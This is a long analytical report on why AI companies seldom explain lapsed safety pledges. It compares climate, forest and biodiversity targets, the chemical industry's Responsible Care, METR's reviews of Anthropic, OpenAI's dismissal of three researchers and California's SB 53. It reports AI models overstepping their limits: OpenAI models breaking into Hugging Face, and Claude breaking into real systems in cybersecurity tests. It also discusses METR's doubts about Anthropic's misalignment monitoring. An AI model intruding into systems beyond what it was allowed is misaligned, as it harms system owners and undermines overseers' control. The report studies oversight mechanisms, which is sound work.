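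The old pledge's lapse also hurt the reception of the new promises. Mowshowitz wrote that Anthropic should no longer use the word "committed" without qualification, and Habryka proposed "intending" instead. Thomas had hoped for detailed criticism of the new policy, but expected very little discussion of whether it was any good. A company that explains why its last promise failed gives readers a reason to discount the next one, so even a company that doesn't mind bad headlines might be reluctant to explain.

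### Climate targets that ended in 2020

Finding out whether candour usually harms a company more than silence takes more than one company's experience, and corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample. In *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025) used companies' annual answers to CDP, an organisation that collects environmental data, to follow 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions by 2020. An unmet target counted as missed if the company was still reporting it in 2021, and as disappeared if the company had stopped reporting it before then.

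| Outcome | Companies | Issued a press release on the outcome | Received media coverage of the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Met | 633 (60.8%) | 12 | 48 |
| Missed | 88 (8.5%) | 0 | 3 |
| Disappeared | 320 (30.7%) | 0 | 0 |

For every company that reported missing its target, then, more than three stopped mentioning it. Finnair's case closely resembles a renewed AI pledge. According to Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025), the airline's financial statements did not mention its 2020 target that year, but the company had set two new targets, for 2025 and 2045.

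Some targets probably disappeared harmlessly, because companies had replaced them with more ambitious ones. Other disappearances look less innocent, since Jiang and colleagues calculated that 63% of the companies that had promised a fixed reduction in total emissions and then stopped mentioning it would have missed the target. The pandemic is a poor explanation for most of the disappearances, because only 15% happened in 2020.

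The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that missed their targets. Twenty-six of those companies acknowledged the failure, 16 of them in plain words such as "missed" or "failed". The three companies that received media coverage, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, were all among those 16. If coverage were unrelated to plain admission, the chance of all three falling in that group would be about one in 200 (16/88 × 15/87 × 14/86). All three are also large, and reporters are more likely to follow large companies, so admission may not be the only reason for the coverage. Journalists apparently found no failure that a company had not already admitted.

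Companies that missed their targets saw, on average, no significant decline in share price, environmental ratings or the tone of their media coverage. Yet their ratings and coverage had improved when they announced the targets. A company could therefore benefit from a promise even if it later broke it, provided nobody noticed. Jiang and colleagues warn that the public may punish forthright companies more than those that hide their failures.

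The companies reported these figures themselves, and those with 2020 targets had better environmental records than others that reported to CDP. Climate targets still face a larger test. Jones (2026) reports in *Emission Impossible* that 84% of S&P 500 companies disclosed a climate target in 2025 and warns that many are at risk. AI pledges may be even easier to drop than climate targets, since few contain a number or a final year.

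### Courts and investors

A company's lawyers might advise against admitting a lapse because customers, shareholders or regulators could use the admission against it. This is a plausible inference, but no AI company is known to have given it as a reason.

The climate study contains some indirect support. Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected, and FedEx's about 4.2% worse, from the day before the news of their missed targets to ten days after it. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, and other events could have moved the shares.

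Targets disappeared at 34% of companies in countries that require environmental disclosure (256 of 750), compared with 22% elsewhere (64 of 291). Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies under more pressure may find it less damaging to make a target disappear than to miss it openly. Another explanation they offer is that companies elsewhere may report success less reliably. If the first explanation is right, a rule that exposes companies to more scrutiny could lead them to say less about the targets they drop, unless it also requires them to report on those targets.

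Investors do not necessarily want a company to keep its promises. *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) examined 2,417 announcements and found that share prices tended to fall when companies announced climate targets, and fell further when the disclosures were more credible. Investors apparently treated a believable promise as a future expense. Shareholders in an AI company might likewise welcome news that it had dropped a costly commitment, even if the news alarmed customers and employees. Fear of investors is therefore a weaker explanation for companies' silence about old pledges than fear of lawsuits.

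OpenAI's long account of how its models broke into Hugging Face shows that legal risk does not always prevent candour. But Hugging Face had already disclosed the intrusion, so silence would have offered OpenAI little protection.

### Two forest declarations

Governments behave similarly, even though they do not worry about share prices. In the 2014 New York Declaration on Forests, 39 countries promised to halve the loss of natural forest by 2020 and end it by 2030. According to Mongabay's *How do the U.N. forest declarations compare* (2021), primary tropical forest loss in those countries instead rose 12.9%, from 6.3 million hectares in 2010–2014 to 7.1 million in 2016–2020.

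In November 2021, 127 countries signed a new declaration at the Glasgow climate summit, promising to halt and reverse forest loss by 2030. The text, in Tasmanian Times' *Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests and Land Use* (2021), opens by listing the Paris Agreement and several other commitments by name. The list does not name the New York Declaration, though "other relevant initiatives" may include it. The new promise was also vaguer than the New York one, which set numerical goals for restoring forests and named palm oil, soy, paper and beef as products to separate from deforestation. United Nations University's *The Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests* (2022) criticises the Glasgow text for lacking enforcement and for omitting major causes of deforestation such as beef and soy.

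The signatories of the Glasgow declaration did not explain what had gone wrong with earlier pledges, although they had the material to do so. The NYDF Platform, a coalition that supports the New York Declaration, had tracked progress for seven years, and it welcomed the Glasgow declaration as a reaffirmation of the same goal. On the day of the announcement, Global Witness' *Glasgow Leaders' Declaration on Forests and Land Use risks being a reiteration* (2021) called the lack of accountability the "fatal flaw" of earlier pledges.

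About 90 of the 127 countries that signed at Glasgow were making such a promise for the first time, so they had no earlier pledge of their own to explain. Only 36 had also signed the New York declaration. Indonesia signed both, but *Glasgow Declaration on Forests and Land-use* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026) reports that one of its officials then called the new commitment "unfair" and said the country would aim for no net loss of forest instead. The paper also finds that global deforestation is at the same level as in 2021.

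The failure of the New York Declaration influenced policy, though not through the next pledge. Mongabay's *Do forest conservation pledges work* (2024) describes that failure as a key reason for the European Union's new law on products linked to deforestation.

### The biodiversity targets

Governments gave a much better account of the Aichi targets, twenty goals for protecting nature that they adopted in 2010 with a 2020 deadline. The targets belonged to an international treaty, the Convention on Biological Diversity, which has a permanent secretariat and receives regular reports from its members. The secretariat's *Global Biodiversity Outlook 5* (2020) reported that the world had fully met none of the twenty targets and partly met six. It divided the targets into 60 elements, much as researchers later divided the White House commitments into indicators. Governments had achieved seven elements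 and made progress on 38. Another 13 had seen no progress or had got worse, and there was too little evidence to judge the remaining two.

The secretariat also listed lessons for the next set of goals, including clearer wording, numerical targets, regular review of each country's actions and shorter delays before countries started work.

At a summit in Montreal in December 2022, governments themselves acknowledged that their previous biodiversity plan had failed. In a decision recorded in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2023), they noted "with deep concern" that their national targets had together fallen short of the global ones, that countries had done too little to carry them out, and that developing countries had lacked the means. They also adopted a successor plan, which builds on the "achievements, gaps, and lessons learned" of the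 old one, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022). They passed separate decisions, equal in standing to the new plan, on monitoring and on reporting and review. Mongabay's *Nations adopt Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022) attributes the old plan's failure largely to countries not monitoring and reporting their progress, which these decisions address.

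This fully answers all four questions for a renewed pledge, and governments had done something similar before. When they missed an earlier target in 2010, the secretariat concluded that they had neglected the underlying causes of biodiversity loss, and governments designed the Aichi targets partly to correct that.

Even so, two good diagnoses have not produced success. According to Dialogue Earth's *World falling short on its commitments to nature*, the first review of the new framework, based on reports from 129 countries, found none of its 23 targets fully on course. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) describes how governments responded in October 2026 with the "Yerevan Pathway", a list of priorities through 2030. Governments at least know four years before the deadline that they are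 behind. No signatory of the 2023 AI commitments has had a similar official review.

### When every signatory must agree

Every signatory must consent to a joint pledge, and those that performed worst have the most reason to refuse an admission of failure. Suppose six companies each have an 80% chance of accepting such an admission. If they decide independently, the chance that all six accept is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. The nearly 200 members of the biodiversity convention did agree to one, although the same calculation would put their chance at practically zero.

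Governments could agree to the admission because it did little harm to any of them. In that passage, they described a collective shortfall without singling out any country. They also promised, in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Mechanisms for planning, monitoring, reporting and review*, that the new reviews would be "facilitative, non-intrusive and non-punitive". Juliette Landry of IDDRI, a French think tank, told Dialogue Earth before the 2026 summit that governments did not want "a narrative that's too negative" while international cooperation was fragile. She was also unsure whether they would name the industries most responsible for the damage.

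The need for consent therefore explains why an admission would be vague better than it explains why there is none. It may matter more among six companies than among 200 governments, because readers can easily work out who is at fault. For example, a sentence in the accord about late safety frameworks would have made many readers think of xAI. But no draft or inside account of the negotiations is known to be public, so there is no evidence that anyone proposed such a sentence or that xAI or anyone else would have objected.

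### Innocent explanations

A pledge states what its signers will do, and its drafters do not normally include a history of the previous one. The accord's terms take up a single page. It is reasonable for the document to leave out the earlier commitments, but the companies and the White House could have discussed them in a press release or a speech on the day of the signing.

An explanation of why the old pledge lapsed may also appear outside the new one, as in Holden Karnofsky's personal post on Anthropic's lapsed promise to pause, or in the forest platform's records. Readers can learn a great deal from such accounts if they know where to look. But outsiders can usually establish only that a company missed a promise, since often only insiders know why.

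Finally, signatories may believe that the old pledge is still in force, and so see no lapse to explain. Nvidia told FedScoop in 2024 that its position on the White House commitments had not changed, and OpenAI was still citing them in June 2026. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals expected companies to keep investing in much of the work even if the pledge ended. That belief would be a good reason not to apologise, but the companies could easily have written in the accord that their earlier promises still applied.

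### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Several of these explanations could be true at the same time. The table shows how firmly each one is established for AI pledges, and which observations would strengthen or weaken it.

| Explanation | Standing | Evidence for it would be | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had to report on the old pledge | Lack of a reporter documented; effect inferred | Signatories discuss the past once an official review exists | They ignore a review they have, as at Glasgow |
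| The new government disowned its predecessor's pledge | Companies' reticence in 2024 documented; motive inferred | Silence mainly after a change of party | Silence between friendly governments, as at Seoul |
| The worst performers must consent | Inferred | An early draft with an admission that a signatory struck out | Equal silence in texts that one company writes alone |
| Admissions create legal or financial risk | Inferred | Lawyers' edits, or more candour where the law protects admissions | Companies with little legal exposure are just as silent |
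| Candour attracts more criticism | Documented in a few cases; size of the effect unknown | Admitted lapses get more coverage than similar unadmitted ones | Lapses that outsiders uncover get worse coverage |
| The text is only about the future | Plausible; untested | Companies publish their own review alongside the pledge | No company review appears anywhere |

Most of this evidence is in private e-mails and drafts, but researchers could use public records to test the effect of candour. They could pair a lapse that the company announced with one of similar importance that outsiders discovered, and compare the coverage in the month after each became known. They would also have to count the lapses that received no coverage, since the main reason to edit a pledge quietly is to avoid notice.

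OpenAI's unfinished rewrite of its Preparedness Framework will be informative sooner. OpenAI is writing it alone, so it needs no rival's consent and has no previous government's pledge to avoid mentioning. It has already published much of what went wrong at Hugging Face, so it has less to lose by admitting those failures again. If the new framework omits them, the most likely remaining explanations are that OpenAI thinks the framework should cover only future plans or that nobody required it to discuss past failures.

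## Deadlines, published records and outside reviewers

A company can require itself to discuss its failures without waiting for a law. Anthropic has gone furthest in this, and other companies have adopted some of the same mechanisms. The mechanisms in the table below carry no automatic penalties, but each makes a lapse easier to see or gives someone a chance to object.

| Mechanism | Who acts | What they see | What happens on failure | How a company can evade it |
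|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated deliverable | Anyone who remembers the date | Whether something appeared | Criticism, if anyone notices | Deliver something thin, or call the date a plan |
| Change log with marked-up text | Readers who compare versions | The new wording, but not the real reason for it | Criticism after the change | Leave a change out of the summary, or rewrite everything at once |
| Publicly graded goals | The company | Its own work | The company reports a miss | Set easy goals or grade generously |
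| Named responsible officer | One employee | Almost everything inside the company | The officer can withhold approval | Appoint someone who won't object |
| Board or trust approval | Directors or trustees | What executives bring to them | They can refuse | Define the decision so that it needs no approval |
| Protected reporting by staff | Employees | Daily practice | An internal investigation | Retaliate, or treat the report as a leak |
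| External review | Outside experts | What the company shares | A critical public report | Limit access, redact evidence or change reviewers |

### Dates, change logs and graded goals

Deadlines make failures easy to see, but exposure does not always make companies comply. Within weeks of the Seoul deadline, two organisations had checked which companies had published a safety framework, but eight of the twenty signatories still had none that November.

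Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap combines deadlines with a public record. When the company completes or "meaningfully" modifies a goal, it moves the old version to an archive called *Previous goals*, which keeps the original wording, target date and outcome. Anthropic completed its goal on testing its filters, but if it had softened the goal instead, readers could have compared the two versions.

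The weakness is that Anthropic both sets the goals and grades them. An outsider can confirm when the company declared success, but can't confirm that its own testers had matched everyone in its bug bounty without seeing what both groups found. Some goals are also easy to meet. In April, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two by launching its ambitious security research projects and finishing an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. Neither step necessarily makes anything safer, although Anthropic did replace the first goal with more detailed ones for the projects themselves.

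Self-reporting can still produce unwelcome news. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report disclosed that the company had failed to notice a gap in its classifiers for eleven months, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report's security findings. Anthropic also raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". The company had promised to report changes and deviations in its safeguards, and it disclosed a gap that nobody outside seems to have known about. This is some evidence that such a promise can work.

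Marked-up text reveals edits that a company would rather not discuss, such as Anthropic's wider escape clause of 2024, but only if someone reads it. It also gives no advance warning. Anthropic promises to publish each new version of its policy on or before the day it takes effect, so outsiders may learn of a weaker rule on the day it begins to apply.

### The officer, the trust and the staff

Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who approves relevant decisions to develop or release models and makes sure the policy has enough resources. Naming one person makes it clear who is responsible. But the officer also proposes changes to the policy, interprets its wording and receives reports that the company has broken it, so a lenient officer could weaken it in several ways. Anthropic partly guards against this by letting staff report violations to another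 executive and by sending complaints about the officer to at least one board member.

Someone can also leave a named post without the public knowing. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, had moved to a different job about three weeks before he mentioned it on LinkedIn, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. OpenAI dissolved that team in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups (OECD, *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, 2026). Those groups may do the work just as well, but outsiders now have more trouble telling who is responsible for it.

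Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has its clearest power over outside reviewers. The company selects them after consulting the board, but the trust must approve the choice. The trustees can block a reviewer they consider too friendly, but they cannot appoint a tougher one. The trust can also require a review of a Risk Report or any section of it, though that review may be kept from the public.

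The timing also limits what a review can achieve. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the Risk Report, then send it to the board and the trust. Reviewers receive it within a week of that and have 30 days to comment, so the two executives have ordinarily judged the risk acceptable before any reviewer reads the report. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the trust consider a report, and may later require this.

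Employees can see things that neither trustees nor reviewers would know to ask about. Anthropic lets them report possible breaches anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and gives the board a quarterly summary of the reports. It also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns. The policy relies on employees who receive the complete Risk Report to object if the public version leaves out too much.

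These rules are sensible, but there is almost no public evidence of how they work. If Anthropic confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board and "may" tell the public. It doesn't promise to publish even the number of reports, so a year with no public disclosures could mean that staff saw no breaches or were afraid to report them.

About once a year, Anthropic must also hire an outside reviewer to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Of the policy's requirements, this comes closest to an independent account of whether the company kept its commitments, but the reviewer checks only procedures, and the policy does not require Anthropic to publish the findings.

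### What METR found at Anthropic

The best-documented test of external review in AI is METR's work on Anthropic in 2026. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and expected the company to update the public text to match the later version. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. METR did not think the report adequately supported Anthropic's February conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) published this review in May and again expected changes to the public version.

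On 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) considered the danger that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful aims of their own. The three METR researchers called the review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to small changes in wording and method but did not change any conclusion.

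Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because training or safeguards would have prevented one. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment, and they were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. They had also read examples missing from the public version, and these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers of the public report could therefore have accepted the right rating for a bad reason. The reason matters because a rating that depends on the models' limitations will stop being true as the models improve.

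METR's assessment, published on 5 November, went much deeper. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models free of charge.

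METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. The exact rate matters because Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research describes a doubling.

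The evidence that METR could publish does not settle whether progress has doubled. The main measurement was an index that combines scores from many tests. On that index, Anthropic's progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave results between 1.1 and 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models to tests less than other companies do.

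METR had seen stronger evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of it, saying it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable, since rivals could learn from the same figures that safety researchers need. METR was allowed to say that its conclusions depended on redacted material, and it published a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that the redactions covered METR's analysis of bottlenecks that might stop progress from accelerating further. The public therefore cannot check METR's conclusion about those bottlenecks.

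METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the public version described a significant speed-up from AI that had "not yet" reached a doubling, while the private version gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

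Anthropic's public wording was defensible, because the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But the wording gave readers the impression that the threshold was far off, which Anthropic's own figures did not support. Readers would have needed to see both versions to notice the mismatch.

METR's disagreement had no formal consequences, because under the policy only Anthropic's own conclusion counts. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the assessment as her colleagues' work, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the assessment, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. The assessment may have hastened that decision, but Anthropic had already warned investors that it might be close.

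There is better evidence that the prospect of review changed what Anthropic did. In July the company had searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real systems. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff collecting transcripts for METR in August found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, but found no other case as serious. Preparing records for an outside reviewer exposed the mistake before METR had written anything about it, though Anthropic might have found the missing set anyway.

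### How independent METR is

Anthropic now gives METR better terms than it did for the misalignment review. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices and that the company cannot veto their conclusions. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

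Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too close to the company, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that an accountant would normally have to decline an audit of people they had lived with or dated.

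Anthropic's policy excludes reviewers who have a financial interest in the company or a family member, partner or housemate who works there, and it applies the same rule to the reviewers' managers. It does not exclude friends or former colleagues of employees. It also warns against using teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with them. METR takes no money from Anthropic, but its reputation increasingly depends on access that the company could withdraw.

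The objection about staffing is stronger. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks do roughly as much as one person does in half a year, and the company has hundreds of millions of transcripts to examine. With that much staff time, METR can investigate one or two questions well, but it cannot supervise the company.

METR has been more candid than Gyges' argument would predict. It said publicly that Anthropic's February report did not support its conclusion, that the August report was inadequate on misalignment, and that its wording on acceleration could have been more informative. METR published the first of these criticisms in May, and Anthropic still expanded METR's access in October. A reviewer captured by companies would probably have been gentler. But METR can only embarrass Anthropic, not make it do anything, so the objection about authority still holds.

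Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter, in addition to access. If a second team could repeat METR's analysis, METR's friendships would matter less. Redactions make the analysis difficult to repeat, so Anthropic would have to give the second team the same private data.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who know what to show them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both accounts.

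OpenAI said that an investigation had found that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details, but said its work required a high degree of trust.

Korbak said OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of how he communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job and that he received no further explanation. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, Balesni had been working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the researchers for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

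These accounts are compatible, because Korbak could have been talking to METR as part of his job and also have shared something that OpenAI's rules prohibited. Outsiders cannot tell whether he did both without seeing the rules and the messages, and neither side is known to have published them. METR's report on the break-in had come out in late August, so the dismissals did not keep it from the public.

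The researchers fear that OpenAI's statements about the dismissals have discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety. Even if OpenAI was entirely right about these three dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell the next evaluator will tend to say less, and the evaluator may never find out what it missed.

A company could reduce this problem by agreeing in writing with the evaluator, before the work starts, on what staff may share and whom they can ask when unsure. Before disciplining anyone over contact with the evaluator, the company could also let the evaluator comment. These measures would also protect confidential information, because employees would have fewer excuses for sharing it. The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. Monitors with direct access to records would depend less on what employees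 dared to tell them.

### An industry standards body

METR chooses its own methods, and another auditor could choose easier ones. An industry standards body could define what a competent audit involves and who may carry it out. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic suggests that independent standards organisations and auditors might examine developers' arguments for safety and enforce high standards by voluntary means. It sees this as a short-term measure and thinks outside bodies responsible for all frontier developers, possibly under national regulation, would be better.

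Signatories of the White House accord of 2026 agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The steps published on 3 December include a date for each company's internal standards, but none for a common standard or for creating a body to write one. The first auditors may therefore have to judge each company against rules it wrote itself.

If the developers fund a standards body and fill its committees, they may adopt whatever the least careful member already does as the standard. To solve the problem, the body would need the power to reject an auditor, publish a member's failures and expel a company that did not correct them. The chemical industry has already tried a common code without most of these powers.

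### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's main trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to join. Members promised to follow principles and detailed codes on subjects such as preventing pollution, avoiding accidents and informing nearby communities. In the programme's early years, members assessed their own progress, no outsider had to verify it, and there were no explicit penalties for falling short.

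King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care program worked. They compared members with chemical companies that had not joined, using 1987–1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal register to which plants must report their emissions. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and adjusted for plant size and type of production, so that a large factory did not look worse simply for being large.

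Members improved no faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. Companies that polluted more for their size and sector had been more likely to join, which suggests that some cared more about the programme's reputation than its discipline. The whole industry became cleaner over the period, so members could truthfully advertise progress that membership did not explain.

If non-members copied good practices from the programme, it could have helped both groups without producing a gap between them, but that would not explain why members fell behind. A later study, *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), followed more than 3,000 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that plants whose owners took part released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not.

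*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, estimated that taking part reduced accidents by about three per 100 plants a year, or 69%. The results for accidents and pollution may differ because an explosion destroys the company's own property and halts its production, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on other people. If so, AI companies should be more likely to keep promises that also protect themselves, such as guarding model weights against theft, than promises that mainly benefit the public.

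The trade association later required outside certification, but both of these studies end before that. Evidence on what certification can add comes from other schemes, such as ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Plants need an outside audit to be certified. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, studied more than 3,000 American facilities and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than the others, even after accounting for their earlier records. But the certified facilities had chosen to seek certification, so part of the difference may be due to managers who already meant to improve.

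An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that changed who chose and paid the auditor gives stronger evidence. Plants there had to send the state regulator a pollution audit and normally hired the auditor themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant had met the pollution limit, and the plants then reduced their emissions.

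The Gujarat audits were compulsory and backed by a regulator, so a voluntary scheme might achieve less. But the result is a reason to worry about the White House accord, under which each company will hire its own auditor. Anthropic's arrangement with METR avoids one of the problems because METR takes no payment, but Anthropic still chooses the reviewer, subject to the trust's approval.

King and Lenox could evaluate Responsible Care only because the law made both members and non-members report the same emissions. AI has no equivalent register. If the accord's signatories became no safer than the companies that refused to sign, researchers would have little data to show it.

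### Which mechanisms have evidence behind them

Of the three measures, outside review has the best evidence that it works. In Gujarat, independent auditing changed what auditors reported and what factories emitted. At Anthropic, outside review revealed misleading wording and led staff to a break-in they had missed. No published METR review of Anthropic in 2026 is known to have stopped a release or kept a burdensome promise in force, so it is not yet clear that outside review can do either.

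Deadlines and marked-up texts reliably help outsiders detect lapses, as the missing Seoul frameworks and Anthropic's edits show. It is much less clear that they prevent lapses. Anthropic met its goal on filters early, but nobody knows how quickly it would have done the work without a public date. These measures are so easy to adopt that a company has little excuse for omitting them.

There is less evidence on publicly graded goals, and most of it comes from one company that grades itself. A named officer, approval by a board or trust, and protected reporting are plausible measures for AI, but there is little public evidence of how well they work. Trustees may have refused a weak reviewer, or an employee's report may have stopped a dangerous test, without anyone outside the company knowing. Companies could supply some of the missing evidence without revealing secrets by publishing how many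 staff reports they received, how many they confirmed, and how often the board or trust rejected a proposal.

The evidence is least favourable to a common code under which members assess themselves and face no penalty for failure. Responsible Care did no better at reducing pollution than having no programme, and perhaps did worse. The White House accord improves on that design by adding an auditor, but much of the improvement could disappear if the company chooses the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and keeps the findings private.

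## Laws and contracts that give pledges force

A company can drop any mechanism it imposes on itself, but it has less freedom when a statute requires it to keep a promise, a court can penalise it for misleading people, or it has signed a contract with someone willing to enforce it. California has gone furthest in the United States. Since January 2026, it has required the largest developers to follow their own safety frameworks and publish a justification for any material change to them, though developers may still make the change. States, nonprofits and individuals have sued over safety claims, but by early December no court or regulator appears to have ruled that a frontier developer broke a safety pledge.

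### What SB 53 requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) places its main duties on developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a framework describing how they manage catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

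The framework must cover subjects such as the security of unreleased model weights and the dangers of using a model inside the company. The company decides what to promise on each subject, and must then keep those promises. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

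The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new text and "a justification for that modification within 30 days", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025). It must also publish a transparency report with each new frontier model and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any catastrophic risk from internal use. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

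The state attorney general enforces the act and can seek up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A company can be penalized for failing to publish a required document, not following its own framework, or making a materially false or misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. According to the official digest reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), a developer may not punish certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a breach of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or colleagues with the power to deal with it. That list does not include outside evaluators, so an employee who takes a concern to one, such as METR, would need to find protection elsewhere.

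### Dropping a safeguard

Suppose a developer's framework requires outside experts to test every new model for help with biological weapons, and the company decides to stop using them. Under SB 53 it would do the following:

1. Revise the framework. It needs no permission from the state.
2. Publish the revised framework and a justification on its website within 30 days.
3. Disclose, in the transparency report for its next model, how far outside evaluators were involved.

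The law would make the change public but wouldn't prevent it. The disclosure might also come too late, because the company could release a model under the weaker rule and publish its justification four weeks later. Anthropic follows a stricter practice, publishing each new version of its policy by the day it takes effect.

The act doesn't define "material modification", as DLA Piper points out, so a company might treat a switch from "outside experts" to "qualified experts" as only a change of wording. The act also doesn't set a standard for the justification, a weakness it shares with the Seoul commitments. But a Seoul signatory that gave a false reason faced only criticism, whereas in California a false justification could itself be a violation.

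If the company kept the old text and skipped the tests, it would break the law. The penalty is small for a company this size, since one with exactly $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A court might raise the total by counting each untested model as a separate violation, but editing the promise would still be the cheapest way to comply.

SB 53 requires a company to give a reason for changing a pledge, but not to say what it left undone under the old one. A company that had missed its testing promise could delete the promise and truthfully explain why the new rule was better, without mentioning that it had broken the old one.

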